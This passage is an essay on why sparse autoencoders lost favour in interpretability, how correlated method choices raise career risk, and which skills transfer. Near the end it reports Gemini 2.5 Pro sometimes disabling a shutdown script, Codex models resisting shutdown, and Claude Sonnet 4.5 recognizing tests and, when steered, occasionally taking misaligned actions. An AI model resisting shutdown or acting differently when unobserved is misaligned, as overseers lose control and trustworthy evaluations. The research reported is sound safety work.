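Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who supervised the CHIVE project, had objected to the DeepMind team's reasoning in 2025. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalize better to unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, so a negative result would count more against that theory of classification than against SAEs. He also thought interpretability researchers had shown poor judgment by often choosing practical tasks on which their methods were unlikely to be especially useful.

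Smith and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that they are now much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. For example, "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In the exchange with Marks, however, a member of the DeepMind team replied that to be justified on practical grounds, SAEs must be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member added that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a substantial gap suggested that SAEs had missed the right concepts. Marks's argument weakens the inference from this one experiment, but it does less to explain why SAEs also struggled with steering and unlearning.

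Marks was considering a different kind of task, where nobody has data that separates a misleading cue from the intended one. His example was the *Sparse Feature Circuits* task, where a researcher can switch off the SAE features for gender without any labeled examples of it. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the demonstration less impressive than it had seemed. He still thinks the method could work where no such shortcut exists, but this is a conceptual argument that has not been strongly tested.

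The clearest practical successes come from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or secret and ask an auditor to discover it. SAEs and similar tools have helped auditors in several of these games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest why these results differ from CHIVE's. Narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word the model must not say, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. With ordinary behavior, the cause is usually visible in the prompt. The tools may therefore be good at finding implanted secrets but not much help in explaining everyday mistakes. Even in the games, Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

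Researchers have also used SAEs to find things they were not looking for, which is the use that Peng, Movva and their co-authors defend. The question marks in the DeepMind data are one example. Kantamneni and colleagues found another when they examined a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A dictionary item that responded to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space. They later ran a linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and got the same answer. This shows that an SAE wasn't necessary, but by then the researchers already knew what they would find. It is harder to say whether they would have thought to look without the SAE.

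A tool that suggests hypotheses is less valuable if they are easy to think of without it. Karvonen's team took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and gave older language models only a description of each behavior. In every case, the models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The test did not involve SAEs, and it covered behavior that somebody had already noticed. The argument for using SAEs for discovery is stronger when a researcher has a large dataset or many transcripts and does not yet know what is odd about them.

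Garriga-Alonso argues more broadly that the field has overcorrected. By his estimate, SAEs still account for only about 80 percent of the variation in activations, but many of their dictionary items are interpretable. Researchers can also allow for the missing part by writing the original activations as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is its error, and checking whether e matters to the computation they are studying. If it does, the dictionary has missed something important. In his view, any full understanding of how a model thinks must include the concepts it uses, and SAEs are the best attempt so far to find them.

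The value of SAEs depends largely on whether full understanding is the goal. The DeepMind team thinks that an approximate account may be enough to detect deception or debug a failure, and in that case a linear probe that works is worth more than an incomplete SAE dictionary. agarriga also admits that SAEs did not help at all with his own interpretability research, which involved networks small enough to analyze by hand. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels take a middle position. They consider it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising idea, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are great.

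### Which kinds of work lost value?

Past engineering improvements to SAEs have a poor record on practical tasks, though Garriga-Alonso hopes that more engineering will produce better SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing under normal conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. Many newcomers were refining architectures during this period, and there was no clear gain on this measure.

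Smith and colleagues recommended that future work focus much less on the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. They were more positive about projects that identify a specific fault, work out its cause and show that a change fixes it. Their example was the Matryoshka SAE, which uses a fairly small change to the training objective and seemed to reduce the tendency of one feature to absorb part of another's meaning. An architecture paper that fixes a specific fault has probably kept more of its value than one that reports only a better reconstruction score.

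Nobody has measured how employers now value each type of project, but the technical evidence supports a rough assessment.

| Kind of work | Change in value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental architecture work | Largest loss | Eight designs brought no clear gain in probing, and good reconstruction can coexist with missing most of the true features |
| Applying SAEs without a baseline | Large loss | Stronger baselines removed much of the apparent advantage, and partly random SAEs can earn similar scores |
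| SAEs as an exploratory tool | Moderate loss | They exposed flaws in datasets and helped in auditing games, but simpler methods could sometimes do the same |
| General work with activations | Little loss, and a gain for linear probes | Probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly at low cost, though newer tools for reading activations did not help in CHIVE |

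## Why is a shared bet riskier than many separate ones?

When a method falls out of favor, a specialist's skills and papers lose about as much value whether she was the only person specializing in it or one of sixty. But if she was one of sixty, the other 59 suffer similar losses at the same time. The group's overall payoff therefore varies more than if its members had made separate bets, and her own recovery is harder. The size of both effects depends on the correlation between people's payoffs, meaning how closely they rise and fall together.

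### Counting independent bets

Suppose that n researchers each receive some career payoff, such as the value employers place on their record after five years. Call the payoffs X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. Each has variance σ², a measure of how far it tends to stray from its expected value, and every pair has correlation r. If r is 0, one person's payoff is unrelated to another's. If r is 1, all the payoffs move in step. The variance of the total consists of n individual variances plus a shared term of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

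Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is this quantity divided by n²:

Var(average) = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If m researchers had independent payoffs, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent bets:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Researchers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
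|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation therefore removes most of the protection that a large number of bets would otherwise give. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula for agents that vote and points out that m can never exceed 1/r. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to scientific trials, where at r = 0.1 a researcher who runs 1,000 trials has about as much independent evidence as one who runs 100. In earlier work on forecasting, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

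Researchers can measure r when they have many outcomes to compare. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured it for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and five were equivalent to almost 2. Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment researchers' careers.

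A simple model at least shows what r would depend on. Suppose each researcher's payoff is the sum of two unrelated parts, one set by how the common method fares and the other by their own ability and luck. Then r is the share of the variance in payoffs that comes from the method. That share is probably high for a newcomer with one paper and lower for someone with ten years of varied work.

The same model shows how much a cohort gains by spreading across methods. Take 100 researchers with r = 0.5 within each method and no correlation between methods. If they all use one method, they amount to 2.0 independent bets. If they split into five groups of 20, each using a different method, each group amounts to 1.9 bets and the cohort to 9.5. Adding 900 more people to the single method would leave its total at about 2.0.

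The effective number of bets describes only the variance of an average, so it can mislead about other risks. One is the chance that every bet fails, which depends on the whole distribution of outcomes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members all copy one common outcome with probability r and otherwise act independently. If r is 0.1 and each of 100 members succeeds with probability 0.3, the formula gives 9.2 effective bets. Nine independent bets would all fail about 4 percent of the time, but all 100 members fail 7 percent of the time, almost always because they copied a common failure.

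### One method or five

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, each method succeeds with probability 0.3. The researchers can all work on one method, or split into groups of 20 across five methods that succeed or fail independently.

| Researchers on a successful method | Chance with one method | Chance with five methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 17% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |
| 40 | 0% | 31% |
| 60 | 0% | 13% |
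| 80 | 0% | 3% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.2% |
| Expected number | 30 | 30 |

If 100 researchers all specialize in one method with a 30 percent chance of success, there is a 70 percent chance that none of them is working on a successful method. If they split across five such methods that succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. In both cases, the expected number of researchers on a successful method is 30, and each researcher has a 30 percent chance of being on one.

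A funder who valued only the expected number of successes would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. The difference matters when the first success is worth much more than later ones, such as when the field urgently needs at least one reliable way to detect deception. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, treat this as a distinctive feature of research. When several teams look for the same thing, society benefits mainly from the best result, because everyone can use it. On that view, five methods are better than one because they give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 30 percent. The difference also matters to any program that could not recover if all its fellows in one year had chosen a method that failed.

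Five methods give this protection only if they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once, although the techniques differ in important ways. In their example, ten protections each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

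If the five methods' risks overlap even moderately, all five are much more likely to fail together. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a common problem defeats all of them, and that otherwise each has an independent 50 percent chance of success. Each method still succeeds 30 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all five fail is 42 percent, compared with 17 percent if their failures were independent. Dung and Mai studied safety failures, not a loss of interest among employers. But the CHIVE experiments give a reason to expect overlap in careers too. SAEs and two newer tools for reading activations all failed to improve the same predictions, so a cohort divided among the three would have been less diversified than it looked.

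### Crowding among displaced specialists

Spreading out improves a researcher's prospects if her method fails, although in the example it didn't change her chance of being on a successful method. Suppose there are 60 specialists and 20 openings for people who need to change direction. If all 60 relied on one method and it fails, each has a one in three chance of an opening. If they were in five equal groups and only one group's method fails, 12 people compete for the 20 openings and all of them can find a place. If 20 equally attractive outside applicants also compete, the chances fall to 25 percent with one shared method and 63 percent with five groups.

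This comparison makes diversification look better than it is, because several of the five methods may fail together by coincidence. A fairer figure is the chance, across every combination of failures, that a specialist loses her method and doesn't get an opening. That chance is given below, assuming no outside applicants and openings filled at random.

| Chance that each method fails | All 60 on one method | Five independent groups of 12 |
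|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 47% | 37% |

Spreading researchers across methods removes most of the individual's risk when methods seldom fail, but it helps much less when most methods fail, because several groups are then usually looking for work at once. If alignment methods have a high failure rate, as seems plausible in a young field, a newcomer whose method fails can't count on finding work just because her peers chose different methods.

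Openings may also become scarcer just when people need them. The job market in mechanistic interpretability is so concentrated that one large employer's decision could displace specialists and remove openings at the same time. Studies of displaced specialists in other fields are a better guide than these invented numbers to how strong crowding is in practice.

A displaced specialist may lose help as well as openings. The people best able to vouch for her usually use the same method, so its failure hurts them too. Her mentor may be learning a new subject, and her coauthors may be applying for the same jobs. If she has an unfinished paper, fewer reviewers will care about its question. If her colleagues had specialized in other methods that still worked, they could have brought her into their projects. One advantage of a close group is that the first member to find a promising new topic can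 tell the others.

### What specialists gain from company

Specializing in the same method also has benefits, which sometimes outweigh these drawbacks. Specialists in the same method can share tools. For example, SAEBench was useful because many people were training SAEs and needed to compare them. If five groups had worked on five different methods, each would have had to build its own training code and tests. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that a single project is best when the advantages of scale exceed those of diversification.

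A crowded method may also fail sooner, which is good for its specialists if it was going to fail anyway. If one specialist in six tests the method instead of building on it, a group of 60 has ten testers and a group of 12 has two. The larger group should find a serious weakness earlier, when its members each have one paper that depends on the method instead of four. About a year and a half passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the negative results from Google DeepMind, and several groups were reporting problems by then. A method with few users might have kept its reputation for longer.

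The effective-number formula also applies to the people testing a method. Ten people who learned from the same mentor and use the same baselines may all make the same mistake. For example, ten studies that compared SAE probes with the weak baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues replaced would all have overrated the probes. A large group won't quickly find out that its method is failing unless some members test it in different ways.

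### Shared blame

Choosing a popular method can also protect a specialist's reputation. Employers may doubt a newcomer's judgment if she chooses an obscure method and it fails, but if many others made the same choice, they may conclude that the mistake was an easy one to make. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses this kind of concern to explain why managers might imitate one another's investments even when their own information suggests they shouldn't.

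In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers receive useful information and the others receive noise, but no manager knows which kind she is. The job market later sees both decisions and the outcome, and judges each manager's ability from them. The model assumes that able managers tend to make the same errors because they see parts of the same truth. If the second manager contradicts the first, the market therefore takes it as a sign that at least one of them lacks ability. If both make the same mistake, the market can blame bad luck that would have fooled able managers too. Lecture slides on the model, *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), call this sharing the blame.

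Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that imitation usually arises even if able managers' errors are unrelated. Their argument also applies to newcomers choosing a research method. Suppose everyone starts by believing that a method has a 55 percent chance of working. Half of newcomers are good judges, whose first impressions are right 90 percent of the time, and the rest are right half the time. On average, then, newcomers' first impressions are right 70 percent of the time.

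The first newcomer likes the method and joins, and anyone who sees this should now give it a 74 percent chance of working. The second has a bad impression, which exactly cancels the first newcomer's good one and leaves her estimate at 55 percent. If employers treated her choice as an honest report of her impression, they would give her a 64 percent chance of being a good judge if it proved right and 17 percent if it proved wrong. Her expected reputation is therefore 43 percent if she joins and 38 percent if she stays out, so she joins despite her bad impression. Later newcomers face the same calculation, so they all join whatever they think of the method.

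The field can lose from this. If her work is worth 1 unit when the method succeeds and wastes 1.5 units when it fails, then at a 55% chance of success, the expected value of her joining is 0.55 − 0.675, or about −0.13. The people who come after her also can't see her doubts. If sixty people choose a method this way, their choices are much weaker evidence for it than sixty independent judgments.

Alignment newcomers probably have less reason to imitate than the managers in the model. Employers can read their papers, and someone who carefully tests a doubtful method shows good judgment even if it fails. But a newcomer who takes a mentor's project has often let the mentor make the choice, which produces the same uniformity even if reputation plays no part. Shared blame also offers only limited protection. Employers might forgive all 60 displaced specialists, but if there are 20 openings, 40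 people still won't get one.

### How should a field divide its people?

A field could avoid some of this by deliberately spreading its people across methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks when it should. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. But if only model building works, they all fail.

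Let pᵢ be the chance that method i would succeed with unlimited workers. In Kitcher's first version, the chance of success with n workers is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The first few people raise the chance most, and later ones add progressively less. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is simply the sum for the two methods. If method 1 is the more promising and there are N workers, the best number to assign to it is

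n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Dividing the workforce is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This is more likely to hold when the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly to added researchers, or their prospects are similar.

Suppose a community has 50 workers, about the number of full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Let the methods' full chances be 0.4 and 0.2, and let k be 0.1. The best division is 28 people on the stronger method and 22 on the weaker, which gives the community a 55 percent chance of success, compared with 40 percent if everyone works on the stronger method. But if k is only 0.01, each person adds much less, and it is better to put everyone on the stronger method. That gives a 16 percent chance, compared with 13 percent for an even split.

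Kitcher's second version allows for critical mass. Progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and levels off when the method has all the workers it can use. Suppose each method can use 100 people and the field has only 50. The chance of success is 20 percent if everyone works on the stronger method and 9 percent if they split evenly. Kitcher finds that a community too small to develop even one method fully should always concentrate on the more promising one.

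Whether a small field should diversify depends on how many people each method needs. Linear probes need few people and little compute, while training large SAEs on a leading company's models takes much more of both. The need for a critical mass of researchers is a good reason not to break up a well-equipped SAE team, but a weaker reason to give ten fellows with small projects the same method.

### Will ambition spread people out?

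Kitcher also considers chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In the illustration with k = 0.1, a chemist among 50 on the stronger method has a 0.8 percent chance of winning. The first to switch to the weaker method has a 1.9 percent chance as its only user. People keep switching until 36 are on the stronger method and 14 on the weaker. Their self-interest gives the community a 54 percent chance of success, close to the best possible.

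Self-interest still leaves too many people on the favorite, and Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competition makes projects too similar. Suppose one of two teams switches to a less similar project, which replaces one joint success and one joint failure with a single success for each team. Society now has a solution in two cases instead of one, a gain of one. The team that switched used to share one prize and now wins one outright, so it gains only half a prize. If the unusual project costs more, the team pays all of the extra cost but gets only half of the benefit. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that neither firms nor society want correlation for its own sake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams choose similar projects because departing from the standard approach is expensive.

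A fellow may lose a lot by leaving her mentor's method, because she gives up the code and advice that make a short project feasible. She also has less to gain from switching than Kitcher's chemists do. Chemists on a crowded method each get only a small share of a prize, but fellowships and employers reward completed papers, so a fellow still benefits from writing a sound SAE paper after thirty-six others have written one. Ambition is therefore likely to spread newcomers across methods less than Kitcher's model predicts.

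The model also assumes that people know each method's prospects, which Kitcher defends as an idealization. In alignment, even the teams that built SAEs could not tell how well the SAEs worked. On a project page titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, Kitcher's model and a related one behaved in qualitatively different ways. They conclude that these models do not establish that competition for priority leads to the best division of labor. This criticism weakens the claim that ambition will produce the division more than it weakens the conditions under which a community should divide itself, because those conditions do not depend on that competition.

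Another difficulty is that Kitcher's chemists can switch methods freely. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* emphasizes that moving scientists between methods is hard in practice, so much depends on planned training and recruitment. Kitcher does note that when a method needs critical mass, nobody benefits from being the first to try it alone, but the head of a laboratory can move a whole group to it. Alignment mentors and team leaders have some of this power, which lets the field change direction quickly but also means that one leader's decision can affect many careers at once.

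Kitcher's solution involves a conflict of interest that better information would not remove. His best division puts 22 people on a method half as promising as the other. They improve the community's chances, but the model measures only whether somebody solves the problem and leaves out what happens to those who worked on the wrong method. A newcomer who agrees that the field should diversify can still reasonably hope that someone else will take the less promising method.

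### Keeping alternatives alive for long enough

The communities in Kitcher's model know the odds at the start, but real ones have to learn them. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, modeled this learning and concluded that a community needs transient diversity. Its members should disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly, but eventually settle on the best one.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An established drug works half the time, and the doctors are unsure whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she currently prefers, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with. If the new drug is better but has an unlucky run, every doctor may give up on it, and then nobody collects the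 data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities with fewer lines of communication learned more slowly but were more often right, because an unlucky run reached fewer people at once.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated these simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that limited communication helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data, and options of nearly equal quality. The earlier result is therefore not a general reason for alignment researchers to share less. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, limiting communication made no detectable difference once the better option succeeded at least 52.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the other. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1 percent for the better option, full communication led to the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took an average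 of 20 rounds. When each researcher heard from only two neighbors, the community was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

Alignment seems to meet the conditions under which early agreement is dangerous. Few people work on any one method, decisive experiments are rare, and the differences between methods can be slight, as they were in the harmful-intent study. But the model matches alignment only loosely. In the model, a method's success rate never changes, whereas researchers keep redesigning SAEs. The simulated doctors also learn about a drug only by prescribing it. An alignment researcher can test an SAE and a baseline on the same data, so the field can correct a wrong choice more easily.

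Rosenstock and colleagues are unsure which real communities the model describes. They are more confident in the need for transient diversity, which held in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things known to help groups solve problems, including habit and sparse communication, work by keeping a variety of solutions under consideration while the group is still deciding. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to maintain this diversity than withholding results. A community can set a higher standard of evidence before it accepts or rejects a method, and it can include some stubborn or exploratory members who keep working on the less popular option.

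The field may have settled on SAEs too early in 2024, as the DeepMind team's remark about over-investment suggests, or abandoned them too readily in 2025, as Garriga-Alonso believes. A few committed specialists help protect against the second mistake. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which seemed physically impossible in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did. A specialist who stays with SAEs because retraining is too expensive may help interpretability in the same way, but she bears most of the risk herself.

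## Which skills carried over, and where did the researchers go?

A specialist who stays with SAEs because retraining seems like too much work may be overestimating how much they would have to relearn, since much of what people learn from an SAE project isn't specific to SAEs. A project can teach at least seven skills, and some are far more useful than others to someone who never trains another SAE. Nobody appears to have measured how well each skill carries over, so these ratings are judgments based on individual cases.

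| Skill | How much carries over | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning sparsity | Very little | Related methods that describe a network with a few active parts |
| Training dictionaries | Some | Training other models on activations |
| Reading feature dashboards | Some | Finding patterns in transcripts |
| Extracting activations at scale | Most | Probes, steering and monitoring |
| Designing causal experiments | Most | Explaining why a model did something |
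| Building benchmarks | Most | Comparing tools of any kind |
| Writing papers | Almost all | Any research job |

### Skills tied to the dictionary

In 2024 the Google DeepMind team found SAE designs that reconstructed activations better for a given level of sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes the team's later change of direction. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster by measuring success on practical tasks. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a slightly lower error would make possible. Someone who became expert at lowering that error therefore has a skill that few other projects need.

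Training dictionaries partly depends on knowing recipes that have little use elsewhere. When Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, they tried training new ones from scratch and training the old ones further, with or without first resetting some dictionary items. On the probing task, these choices made no systematic difference as long as the data included real chatbot responses, so knowing the best recipe was of little use even to people who still used SAEs. More general skills, such as preparing activations as training data, have other uses. Karvonen helped maintain a popular library for training SAEs and later worked with Chua and colleagues to train activation oracles, one of the tools that CHIVE tested.

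A feature dashboard is a page that shows which texts most activate a dictionary item and which words the item makes a model more likely to produce. Researchers read it to decide what the item represents, although software now writes many of the labels. In the pre-release tests reported in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, an automated system supplied most of the labels, but people had rewritten the labels of all four items that the researchers selected for further study.

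The habit of reading many examples closely and proposing an explanation is useful beyond dashboards. Members of the Google DeepMind team used it on transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for strange behavior and signs that the model recognized tests. The team regards a dashboard as weak evidence on its own. It would be more impressed if a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often a model resorted to blackmail.

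### Skills that work without a dictionary

Linear probes and steering vectors, like SAEs, require someone to collect activations and decide which layer and tokens to take them from. Smith and colleagues compared several options for their harmful-intent probes, and layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model gave the most reliable results. Taking the highest value across the whole prompt was generally best, though reading one token at the end of the user's message worked about as well.

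Larger models add engineering problems. In February 2026, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and services, published a post on harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model. A fellow who has worked with the nine-billion-parameter model understands the principle but may never have handled a model a hundred times larger.

Skill at causal experiments, in which a researcher changes one thing and measures the effect, carries over especially well. Karvonen and Rager's early SAE test involved removing a misleading cue from a classifier that had already learned it. Karvonen later coauthored a MATS project, led by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, on preventing a model from learning such a cue. Every training example contained the cue, and the researchers could not change the data. According to the Google DeepMind team, which supervised the project, several ideas failed before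 the fellows succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations. The earlier test had removed a concept and measured the effect to evaluate SAEs, and this project used the same approach to control training.

The same skill applies to prompts. The team sees little difference between designing a careful intervention on activations and choosing a small edit to a prompt, because both require ruling out other explanations.

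Karvonen's experience building benchmarks carried over from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) to CHIVE. Both projects required defining success and automating the scoring. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two language models on CHIVE's results, and both became substantially better at predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. They improved even on prompts with a planted hint, a type the training had not covered.

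Writing papers is useful in any research job, but a list of papers may count for less than newcomers expect. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. For them, the strongest evidence about a candidate, ahead of publications, was having worked with the person or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. So a specialist whose papers have lost value can still be a strong candidate if her mentor thinks highly of her and employers respect the mentor's judgment.

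### The Google DeepMind team's account of its pivot

A pivot is a researcher's move to a topic or method some distance from their earlier work. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues planned to explore models trained to be deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and comparisons between versions of a model. By December their team had gone further and dropped near-complete reverse engineering of models as its main goal. It now chose problems by how much they mattered for the safety of advanced AI and tried the simplest method first.

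The Google DeepMind team gives the most confident account of skills carrying over. It says interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes "transfer well" to important problems outside the traditional field. It singles out their ability to work with a model's internals, investigate one behavior in depth, and test hypotheses without a known correct answer. It also values tools that help researchers find explanations nobody had considered, and it still includes SAEs among them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) says SAEs are "pretty great" when a researcher doesn't know what is happening in a model, but simpler tools work better when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

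One investigation by the team shows how far its work had moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer, and the instructions warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

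The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied, so they never had to examine its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

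The case supports the claim about deep investigation, but a careful researcher with no interpretability training could have done the same experiment, which limits what that skill is worth in the job market. The team concedes that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability" and that it is hard to judge whether the field has too much or too little of it. The skills that transfer best are often ones that most other researchers also have, so a specialist who relies on them will face more competitors than she did as an SAE expert.

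The team is also judging its own skills. Its members chose the examples and have an obvious interest in believing their years of training were worthwhile. They don't compare how interpretability researchers and other machine learning researchers did on the same problems. Their account is good evidence that experienced people can change direction and still do useful work, but it doesn't show how much their interpretability training helped.

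### Steering a model that recognizes tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files before an inspection. The model did not misbehave, but its responses often mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. This evaluation awareness made the good behavior hard to interpret. The researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it did not suspect a test.

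They made a steering vector from two short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt, P₁, describes an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second, P₂, describes an AI having a conversation with a user. If a(P) stands for the activations at the last token of prompt P, the vector is

v = a(P₁) − a(P₂)

Much of what the prompts have in common cancels out, leaving a direction that roughly represents being in a test. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the activations x at every token of the scenario:

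x′ = x − αv

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. Anthropic tested vectors from four such pairs, along with ten SAE directions with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

| Test | Responses mentioning a test, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
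| 100 scenarios offering a chance to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 scenarios on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios on financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the 100 scenarios, every vector significantly reduced the model's mentions of a test. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE directions. These reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was probably not the only cause of the misconduct. Even with steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of the same scenarios.

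The Google DeepMind team emphasizes that the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did no better despite the field's enormous investment in them. In 2024, the team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. The work required only a partial understanding of the model, which supports the team's view that interpretability researchers can be useful without fully explaining a network.

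Anthropic's own description makes the comparison look less one-sided. The researchers tuned steering strengths by trial and error and did not put the two kinds of vector on a common scale, so it was not a controlled test. In a second experiment, with longer simulated conversations, they highlighted two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behavior, one derived from a pair of prompts and the other an SAE item. Earlier in the investigation, they had also used SAEs to compare an early version of the model with the final one, and found that items for fake and fictional content had become more active on these scenarios.

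If the two methods performed about equally well, the pair of prompts is the better choice for this task because it doesn't require training an SAE first. Both methods require nearly the same skills. A researcher has to know how to change activations, find a usable strength, and include a control that could show the result to be spurious. An SAE specialist may have learned all three.

The people who did this work were not typical displaced specialists. They belonged to a team of five led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, and they had early access to new models and, according to the DeepMind researchers, unusually good judgment about what to explore. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project at MATS, is a closer example for newcomers. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that he and his collaborators trained models to behave differently in tests and in normal use, then steered them to behave during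 a test as they would in normal use. Anthropic later used prompts from the resulting paper to make steering vectors for Claude Opus 4.5.

On that model, steering again reduced mentions of a test but had little effect on misaligned actions. Hua suspects that changes in training made the model's good behavior depend less on thinking about tests. The fellow's work was useful to a leading company within months. But a result from one model may not hold for the next, so steering specialists face some of the same risk as SAE specialists.

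### Where five researchers went

Lee Sharkey kept working on the same question after changing methods. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked on SAEs as a research engineer at Conjecture, where he saw them as a solution to superposition. He also cofounded Apollo Research, a safety organization, and was still there in January 2025, when he and his colleagues published their survey of open problems. He also coauthored *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, according to a coauthor's publication list, ML Anthology's *Tigges, Curt*.

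He now leads a team at Goodfire that has worked on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights, instead of its activations, into understandable parts. His knowledge of superposition, and of how a decomposition can mislead, is still relevant. But he had founded an organization before this move, so his career is weak evidence of what a fellow with one paper could expect.

Karvonen is a better example for newcomers, though he also started with some experience. His résumé lists 20 months as a research engineer at the software company Galois before he joined MATS in April 2024. At Galois he built tools that used language models to rewrite and check code. After SAEBench he received a one-year grant for independent research, then worked with another MATS mentor, Owain Evans. By August 2026 he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where he led the work on CHIVE.

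Karvonen probably developed much of the engineering skill behind these projects in his earlier job, so his success is only weak evidence about what SAE research teaches. His research positions in those 28 months also appear to have been grants or fellowships. He may have preferred them, but people who need a permanent job may not get one quickly, even if their skills transfer well.

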